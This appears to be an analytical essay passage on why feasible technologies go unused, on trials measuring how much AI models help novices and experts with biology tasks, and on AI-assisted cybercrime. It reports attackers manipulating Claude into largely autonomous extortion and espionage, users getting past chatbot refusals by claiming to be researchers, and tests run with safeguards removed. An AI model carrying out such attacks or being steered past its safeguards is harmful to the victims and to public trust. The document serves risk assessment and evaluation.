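Terrorists have mostly passed over exotic weapons because ordinary ones served them better, so their choice shows little restraint. A feasible technology that someone left alone despite having a great deal to gain from it would be stronger evidence against the technological imperative. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas have both collected possible examples.

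### How the collectors chose their cases

For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect it. This narrow definition would exclude Germany's decision not to use nerve agents against the Allies, because Germany feared retaliation against its own cities. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then study the most promising.

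AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* investigates three cases: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates the value forgone at trillions of dollars a year for geoengineering by mid-century, billions a year for nuclear power, and trillions in total for challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines. It also lists eleven "plausible cases" that the group has not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

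In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas covers a much wider range, naming around two dozen candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, radiological weapons, several biological weapons programmes, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

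Many of Maas's cases involve oversight, error or fading interest rather than refusal. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications, went ahead in 1963, but the government lost interest as communications satellites improved. All three cases show that a feasible technology can go unused for a long time, but nobody in them turned down a large reward.

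### Solar geoengineering: what it would cost and who would gain

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 kilometres up. The physics is known to work because volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in the same way. Mount Pinatubo emitted about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius over the next two years (*The Geoengineering Put*, 2026).

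One country could use the technology to change everybody's climate, even though it is not a weapon. Suddenly stopping a long programme could also do great damage. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, expect the warming it had masked to return within one to three years.

Cost estimates for stratospheric aerosol injection depend on how much cooling they assume. Harvard's engineering school reported an estimate by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner of $2 to 2.5 billion a year over the first 15 years of a programme. Smith's later study, *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020), put the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. Both figures are far below the possible global benefits, which Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) put at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

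The economist Martin Weitzman called the result a "free-driver" problem. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave it to others, but cooling the planet is cheap enough that one country might do it for everybody. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025), which proposes lifting the material through a hose instead of flying it up, extends this reasoning into a probabilistic version of the technological imperative. It accepts that most countries and organisations have no interest in geoengineering, but argues that very low costs would create so many possible actors that at least one would be more likely to try.

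However, far fewer actors could deploy stratospheric aerosols if doing so requires aircraft. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a programme that cools the planet by one degree by 2050. It would need a hundred or more large, high-flying aircraft of a kind that does not exist today. Only about ten states have the aerospace industry to build these aircraft, and the manufacturers depend too heavily on their governments to defy them. Of those ten, only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition. The scenario is deliberately extreme, and more countries could carry out a slower or regional programme.

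The reward is also smaller when calculated for each actor separately. Heninger put the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, which is less than 0.04 per cent of American national income. He assumed the programme would cost $1–10 billion a year, so at Smith's figure of $18 billion per degree the gain could disappear. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for a similar amount or less, and an oil company would gain little and risk a backlash. Rick Korzekwa's summary of the project, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, concedes that the real temptation in these cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

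Governments also lose little by waiting. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, notes that aerosol injection could start to lower global temperatures within months, though its effects on regional rainfall are uncertain. A government can therefore put off the decision until warming becomes much more harmful. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* describes the consequences of climate change for human societies as marginal so far. If so, governments have even less reason to deploy now. The fact that no one had deployed aerosol injection by 2026 is therefore poor evidence of restraint.

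### Opposition to geoengineering research

The lack of research is harder to explain this way, because experiments are cheap and would inform a later decision. Heninger attributes it to opposition to publishing scientific papers, running outdoor experiments and using the technology. Until 2006 an informal taboo limited journals to one or two papers on the subject a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than fifty a year.

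Opponents had more success against outdoor experiments. By Heninger's account, most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and government funders tended to follow their advice. Environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments when they were proposed, allying with indigenous groups where possible. Neither of the two outdoor aerosol experiments that researchers attempted between 2010 and 2023 took place. Harvard suspended a related project, SCoPEx. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) quotes Smith as counting zero stratospheric field experiments on aerosol injection up to then.

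Korzekwa points out that this opposition partly sustains itself. Critics object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but showing that would require experiments. Restraint at the research stage also keeps feasibility low. Nobody has built the aircraft, and Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of papers, nobody knows whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. A future historian might conclude that geoengineering went unused because it was not ready, and overlook that people had kept it from becoming ready.

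### Where geoengineering stands in 2026

Solar geoengineering has begun to attract funding. SRM360's *What’s New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* ranks the investors in Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, first with $75 million, ahead of the British government with $64.2 million. The ten largest funders have spent or committed about $335 million, less than 2 per cent of what Smith estimates one degree of cooling would cost for a single year. SRM360 adds that little is known about what China might do.

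The best-funded groups have not announced plans to use the technology. Britain's research agency ARIA is funding five outdoor experiments. Only one takes place in the stratosphere, where it exposes milligrams of mineral dust before bringing all of it back to the ground. According to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, Stardust planned to begin tests in April 2026 inside an aircraft flying at 18 kilometres, drawing in outside air instead of releasing particles. It is unclear whether those tests have begun, and SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists the status of Stardust's work as undisclosed. *From Particles to Policy*, three of whose four authors are Stardust researchers, calls deployment "premature". This is weak evidence of what Stardust would do if a government asked it to deploy the technology, because a company that hopes to sell to governments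 has good commercial reasons to sound cautious.

Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases balloons containing sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, specialists largely oppose the company because they think it discredits more responsible research. It has continued despite their disapproval, which suggests that professional norms do little to restrain people who don't depend on the profession for jobs or grants.

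Governments are divided on solar geoengineering. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) says there is still no agreement on who would decide on its use. According to the University of Houston (2026), legislators in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills since 2023 to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have passed bans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* attributes these bans to misinformation, so they may not be a response to the technology's real risks.

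Scientific opinion may be shifting too. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant "coming out party". However, hundreds of researchers have signed a call for an international non-use agreement that would end public funding for solar geoengineering, and University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports a legal analysis that favours their position. Hiar (2026), in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*, reports a new motive for the research, a former Trump adviser's argument that it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. If the technology is used in the 2030s, restraint will only have delayed it.

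### Mirror life: restraint before the technology exists

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse both. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody can build a mirror cell.

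In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They argued that immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack them. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade and a large investment. They asked funders not to support such attempts, but wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that work.

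Institutions responded quickly. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium, but these steps are only advisory. Researchers disagree about where to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

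The restraint shown over mirror life is weak evidence about whether people resist tempting technologies, because most of the foreseeable benefits come from mirror molecules and hardly anybody has a reason to want a whole mirror organism. Adamala and her colleagues gave up work they had found interesting, but no company or army gave up a product. Restraint will be tested harder if mirror ribosomes become profitable and the remaining steps to a mirror organism become easy. The case will then be unusually informative, because researchers singled it out before anyone knew the outcome.

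### Cloning and challenge trials

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Many countries ban the attempt, but the United States has no federal ban, so the law cannot fully explain this. Cloning animals often fails or produces unhealthy offspring, which makes human trials abhorrent to most doctors. Demand is also low, because infertile couples have better options. Since bans, professional norms and weak demand all discourage human cloning, we cannot tell from this case which matters most.

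Gene editing gives some idea of how far norms can be trusted without the other two. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, despite a broad consensus among his colleagues against doing so. He had expected the work to make him famous. A court later sent him to prison, but by then the twins had been born.

Challenge trials are a better example of a norm at work, because there was real demand for them. Korzekwa argues that they might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The method was feasible and familiar, since researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Yet the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Ethics committees usually decide whether a trial may go ahead, and they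 are blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit for lives saved by speed. It is still unclear who was tempted to run these trials and held back. Vaccine makers could already sell all they produced, so an earlier start might have earned them little, and most of the benefit would have gone to the public.

### What a list of unbuilt technologies can show

Maas thinks his survey may underestimate how common restraint is, because rejected proposals leave few records. Also, when a government turns down a promising weapon because of its risks, later observers may assume that the weapon would never have worked.

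The opposite bias is also possible, because both projects set out to find restraint, and people looking for it can mistake an ordinary commercial failure for a choice. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Poor performance is the simpler explanation, since touring required more range than the batteries of the time could provide. Fashion may still have played a part, and more demand might have brought better batteries sooner.

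These biases could be large. Suppose a collector had 100 candidates, but only 10 were real refusals of a workable technology. If only one real refusal in ten had left a public record, the true number would be 100. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Even a perfect list of refusals would not show how often people refuse powerful technologies, because neither collection counts the ones they built. Ten refusals would be a high rate among 20 such technologies and a negligible one among 2,000. The nuclear studies avoid this problem by first listing the countries capable of building a bomb and then checking which did. Researchers could do something similar with lists of possible inventions drawn up in advance. For example, of the three military uses of fission that the American committee listed in 1941, the United States adopted bombs and submarine engines but abandoned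 radioactive dust. Three entries are too few to estimate a rate of refusal, but a few hundred from old planning documents would be enough.

Until somebody does that, the most useful question about each case is whether an actor able to develop the technology gave up a large gain for itself. The answers below are judgements, and better evidence could change several of them.

| Case | Was it feasible? | Main obstacle | Did a capable actor refuse a large gain? |
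|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Physics shown, aircraft not built | Opposition to research, little cost to waiting | Doubtful so far |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Yes | Public opposition and regulation | Partly: much of the benefit is public health |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Yes | Medical ethics and cautious committees | Governments probably did, companies probably not |
| Human reproductive cloning | Perhaps, with many failures | Bans, norms and weak demand | No |
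| Mirror life | Not yet | Scientists' warning | No |
| Early electric cars | Yes, with short range | Better competitor | No |

Nuclear power and challenge trials come closest to being cases where societies held back a technology despite a strong incentive to use it. Korzekwa estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and safety rules have raised the cost of building American plants about tenfold. In both cases, the regulators, voters or committees who refused would not have received most of the gain. Societies can evidently forgo very valuable technologies when the people who can block them have little to gain from them. A secret weapons programme is different because the government that expects to benefit also decides whether to proceed.

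Maas identifies some conditions that have made restraint by a single country easier: slow development with uncertain benefits and no profitable intermediate products, control by one institution, and public aversion. Geoengineering has met the first condition fairly well, since a partly built fleet of aircraft would have no obvious buyer. Maas considers all three conditions weaker or absent for AI, whose developers can sell each improvement as they make it.

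## Experiments: what people can do when willingness is supplied

When a technology goes unused, outsiders often can't tell whether people chose not to use it or could not have made it work. An experiment can separate the two because the organisers recruit participants, give them a goal, pay for their time and equipment, and remove any risk of arrest. If the participants still fail, lack of motive is unlikely to be the reason. Such studies help estimate the chance of success in the expected-harm formula, but not how many people want to cause a catastrophe or what share of them would try.

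### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would next build a nuclear weapon. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only public sources. Even in small numbers, the weapon had to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the project, with redactions.

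Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists could contact the supervising committee only in writing, so that no committee member's expression could reveal that they were on the right track. After they finished, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

Nobody built the bomb, so this was only an expert's judgement. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts doubt that the physicists succeeded as fully as they believed. Two reviewers wrote a critique for the original report, but censors have blacked out much of it. In a part that is still legible, the reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than the physicists did. The physicists had chosen the harder of two types of bomb, partly because they found it a more appealing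 problem.

A paper design also leaves most of the work undone. The experiment's report estimated that the plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The physicists assumed that the country also had laboratories, workshops and explosives plants. Three people could produce the design, but the rest of the work needed something like a state, and Iraq and Libya later failed at it.

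Frank ranked the three men in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and they could use Livermore's computers. Their one success is good evidence that a talented team could design a nuclear weapon from public sources, but it doesn't show how often other teams would succeed. At most five more countries have built nuclear weapons in the six decades since, so the design was probably not the main obstacle for most countries.

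### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons depend more on skill than on industrial facilities, and AI might supply some of that skill. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system improves what a person or group can do. Early studies mostly tested planning. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams planned biological attacks with and without the AI models of the time. Using the models made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. The few early laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer.

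Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a much larger trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

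The main outcome was whether participants completed a core set of three tasks. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours AI, and the interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
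| Grew cells successfully, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

Very few people in either group completed the core set of tasks, and slightly fewer did so with AI. The AI group did better at growing cells. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about 6 per cent of the time. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

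The pooled estimate combines all five tasks in the trial and gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped. Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered outcome. Together, the results suggest that AI helped a little, mostly by helping people start the tasks and get further through them.

### What the null result can exclude

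A null result means that a trial found no clear difference, not that no difference exists. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core set. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result, and their forecasts were 12 and 27 per cent respectively. Both sets of figures imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate.

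So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes the predicted ratios of about 2.2. The trial showed that the tasks were much harder than people had expected, but it did not refute their predictions of how much AI would help.

The trial does provide strong evidence against much larger effects. If AI had raised the completion rate tenfold, about fifty of the 77 people with AI would have completed the core set, but only four did. Among novices, the models of mid-2025 did not produce anything close to the tenfold rise in capable people that Montague's figures allowed for.

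The share of novices who could make a dangerous virus would be lower than the 5 per cent who finished, because participants did the tasks separately, some tasks were simpler than the real work, and nobody had to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

Newer models may have made this result out of date. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' exchanges with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The organisers had also expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it turned out easier than they thought. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which would presumably have prevented some of the failures, but comparing advice can't show how many more novices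 would have finished.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the computer scientist David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is slightly too strong, since Hong and colleagues did set an upper limit on uplift, though only for the models, novices and tasks they tested.

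### Experts and newer models

Researchers have found much larger effects when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were right just over 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was actually about three and a half times as high. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the two groups scored about the same. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that AI may provide substantially more uplift for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is plausible, although the two trials also used different tasks.

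Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested newer models, mostly with trained scientists. It published the results in its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. All the exercises in the table ended with a written plan and involved no laboratory work. In the last two, teams designed ways to protect crops from an engineered disease.

| Published by | Participants | Outcome |
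|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Biologists with PhDs: 12 with the new model, 10 with an older one, 6 with only the internet | Average of 4.3 critical errors with the new model and 6.6 with the older one; no complete plan |
| Anthropic, April | 10 biologists with PhDs, all with AI | No plan that graders thought both much improved by AI and likely to succeed |
| Anthropic, June | Five teams of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Moderate to high uplift on most steps; critical gaps in every plan |
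| Anthropic, June | 7 chemists with AI, 3 with only the internet | Significant uplift; plans plausible on paper but with unsolved problems |
| Anthropic, June | 3 specialist and 3 generalist biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams |
| Anthropic, September | 2 specialist and 3 generalist biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell the teams apart |

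The 12 biologists with the new model did significantly better than those with only the internet. Their task had 18 points at which an error would make the whole procedure fail. A plan with four such errors fails, as does one with seven, so it is hard to convert a better score into a higher chance of success. As a rough illustration, if each point were equally difficult and errors were independent, an average of 6.6 errors would imply a 0.03 per cent chance of an error-free plan, and an average of 4.3 would imply 0.7 per cent. An average of 1.8, below which Anthropic would consider the result notable, would imply 15 per cent. On these assumptions, models could improve for years with almost no visible effect on the chance of success, and the next improvement of similar size could then raise it substantially.

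The groups were small enough for a few individuals to change the result. Biologists using one older Claude model averaged fewer critical errors than those using its successor (5.6 compared with 6.6), although they had four days for the task instead of three. The generalists' lead in June also disappeared in September. Every team in the crop exercises used AI, so they cannot show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it. Expert graders estimated that the work the June teams did in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured the difference.

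Anthropic's trials also suggest that AI is more useful to people who already know the subject. In the September exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A group of Anthropic's research fellows, who were not weapons specialists, produced plans that raters judged only marginally feasible. In April, several experts had the opposite impression, that the model helped most where the user knew least. That impression may be wrong because, as one of them pointed out, people find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field.

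### Useful answers and completed tasks

Grading a model's answers costs much less than watching people work for eight weeks. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting technology, launched a test of this kind at the United Nations in July. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, it reports grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each model got one written question at a time, with no follow-up. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide.

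The models refused 57 per cent of requests and answered another 15 per cent after warning that the request was harmful. The share of requests answered rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose. Two of the 27 models had their safeguards removed, which raised the average. Assuming each model answered the same number of questions, about a quarter of the answers from the other 25 were still useful.

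Tech Against Terrorism defines uplift as what a model provides beyond what a person could assemble from public sources, whereas Hong and colleagues measured the difference between what people did with and without AI. These two measures can give very different results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in the laboratory trial who could use o3 as much as they liked, with its safety filters off, completed the core set no more often than people without it.

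To get a result from a model's answer, a person has to ask the right question, judge whether the answer is correct, carry it out and combine it with other steps. If a project needs ten pieces of advice and each is right 90 per cent of the time, all ten will be right only about 35 per cent of the time. A person who can spot and correct mistakes will do better, which may be why experts seem to gain more from AI. A completed task therefore shows more than a useful answer does, because somebody must have got through every step rather than just one.

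Tests of single answers can also understate the danger, because a real user can rephrase a refused request or continue the conversation. The article argues that small amounts of help and encouragement add up over a long exchange. It also counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. This count is evidence that attackers use AI, but not that the victims would have lived without it.

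### How volunteers differ from attackers

Volunteers may try less hard than someone who badly wants to succeed. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completion, barred them from studying the tasks at home, and ended the trial after eight weeks. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for about five years and could choose its own methods. The trial may therefore underestimate the chance that a patient, well-funded group would succeed.

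Attackers also face difficulties that the trial's organisers removed. They have to find premises and materials without attracting attention, and they risk prison or an accident if they make a mistake. Fear and secrecy damaged the work of even Soviet weapons scientists, who had state support. Attackers who use commercial AI have to get past the safeguards that the organisers had switched off. For an isolated novice, these obstacles probably outweigh any extra determination, so the trial's success rates are likely to overstate what such a person could achieve.

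The bias in uplift is harder to judge than the bias in success rates. Secrecy could make AI more useful to an attacker, because AI can take the place of a colleague the attacker is afraid to ask. The trial captured some of this effect, since neither group could ask anyone for help.

Zhang points out that automated tests, exercises with experts and uplift trials each assume a different kind of attacker, often implicitly. He proposes that evaluators describe the attacker in advance by technical sophistication, subject knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. This would make results easier to compare, but all six attributes concern opportunity rather than willingness.

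AI could also affect willingness, since groups try more often when they expect to succeed, as Bunn noted. A trial with paid volunteers cannot measure this effect. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. If would-be attackers overestimate AI in the same way, it could increase the number of attempts more than it increases each attempt's chance of success.

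## Cyberattacks: a field where means are cheap and motives common

Cybercriminals already have the motive that researchers have to supply in an experiment. A thief with a laptop can attack thousands of strangers, try again after each failure and collect money within days. According to Communications of the ACM, a rented toolkit, a stolen login and a cryptocurrency wallet are now enough to run an international extortion ring. Criminals sell one another software and access to victims' networks, so a newcomer can buy most of what a weapons programme has to build. Punishment is also unlikely because, according to CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*, most police forces won't pursue a case if the victims are overseas.

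Cost, the need for organisation, delay and fear of retaliation all held back weapons programmes, but they are weak obstacles to cyberattacks, so if feasibility predicts harm in any field, it should do so in this one.

Technical feasibility does predict cyberattacks up to a point. In 2024 the FBI's internet crime centre received nearly 860,000 complaints, or about 2,350 a day. Binder's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents records 593 events in 35 years. The comparison is loose, because each complaint comes from one victim and many online scams involve no hacking. But when the methods are cheap and the reward is quick, many people evidently take the opportunity. It is less clear whether harm rises in proportion as the methods improve, or whether cheap methods lead to catastrophe as well as crime.

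### The missing wave of AI crime

AI offers a test of whether better means bring more harm. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, expected that it might increase both the number of attackers and the types of crime they commit. In May 2025 Malcolm Murray, who had led the work on the four-term risk model and surveyed cybersecurity experts the year before, asked where all this crime was. Murray (2025) noted that AI models had been outscoring the average person on coding tasks for three years and writing more convincing emails than people for four.

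The losses that Americans reported to the FBI show why he was puzzled:

| Year | Reported losses | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |

Losses grew every year, but they grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The slower growth afterwards rules out a sudden AI-driven explosion in reported losses by the end of 2024. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, because the pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom probably inflated losses in those two years.

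One possible explanation is that criminals used AI without anyone detecting it. A victim who loses money to a fraudulent email rarely knows whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Even for deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people), Maras (2026) writes in *AI Crime* only that criminals have "supposedly" used them in several cases. But a large rise in total crime would be visible even if nobody could tell how much of it involved AI.

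A better explanation for the modest totals is that AI speeds up only part of the work. Criminals also have to find victims worth robbing, win their trust or negotiate with them, and launder the proceeds. If writing messages and breaking in took up a fifth of a gang's time, and AI halved that, each job would take 90 per cent as long and the gang could do about 11 per cent more of them. More than a third of the losses in 2024 came from investment fraud, in which criminals often spend weeks persuading a victim to hand over money. AI can help with persuasion too, so this bottleneck may not last.

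Safeguards also seem to matter. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh studied online cybercrime communities and found little uptake of AI. They found that the restrictions built into the major chatbots were significantly reducing harm, although some members had begun to get round them. They also found that many members had ordinary IT jobs and were panicking about losing them to AI, which could motivate them to go further into crime. AI might therefore increase the number of criminals even if it gave them no technical help.

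Defenders can use AI too. In a study that CivAI cites, an older Claude model detected well over 90 per cent of fraudulent emails, including several that had fooled people, with few false alarms.

If criminals were slow to change their habits or relied on chatbots that refused to help, the wave of attacks was only delayed, and better tools with fewer restrictions would bring it. If criminals are limited by how much money they can launder and how many gullible victims they can find, better hacking tools would make much less difference.

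### AI-run extortion and espionage

Within months of Murray's question, AI companies were describing attacks in which AI did much of the work. Global Initiative's *Democratizing cybercrime* reports that an attacker manipulated Claude into attacking 17 companies almost autonomously in September 2025. This account seems to merge two cases that Anthropic published separately.

In the first case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private. In the second, which Anthropic detected that September, a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the spying campaign.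 Some logins that Claude reported obtaining did not work, so people still had to check its results.

Earlier, in 2024, a little-known group called FunkSec briefly became the world's most prolific user of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its members apparently had limited skill, but Global Initiative cites an analysis in which the security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of their code. Check Point also noted that some of the data FunkSec claimed to have stolen came from older leaks, so the group's ranking may reflect exaggerated claims as much as actual damage.

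*UAT-10147*, by the security research team Cisco Talos, describes a Chinese-speaking crime group, discovered in early 2026, that used AI at many stages of real intrusions. Talos judges that such tools let attackers work at a larger scale with less expertise. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, a regular review by a large panel of scientists, treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 and described real ones in 2026.

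UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, concludes that AI has made cybercrime more successful, efficient and scalable than ever. The Edinburgh researchers disagree, and say their findings contradict reports from the security industry, which has an interest in selling protection. The two views can be reconciled, because capable groups can be using AI in serious attacks while most people on criminal forums get little from it. Anthropic's trials with biologists suggested a similar pattern.

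None of these cases shows how much total harm has changed. Communications of the ACM reports that ransomware incidents rose by 126 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Such counts usually rely on the gangs' own announcements of their victims. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments, which analysts can trace through public cryptocurrency records, fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, as police disrupted large gangs and more victims refused to pay. More attacks therefore need not bring more profit, which is what attracts new criminals.

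### Claude Mythos and the jump in ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected companies access so that they could secure their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", meaning that defenders get a powerful tool before attackers do. Some specialists doubted the danger was real. According to the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt.

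Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software, and building an exploit that uses it to do something unauthorised. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit building, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the disagreement about Mythos arose because testers had used different versions, including an early one that was close to GPT-5.5.

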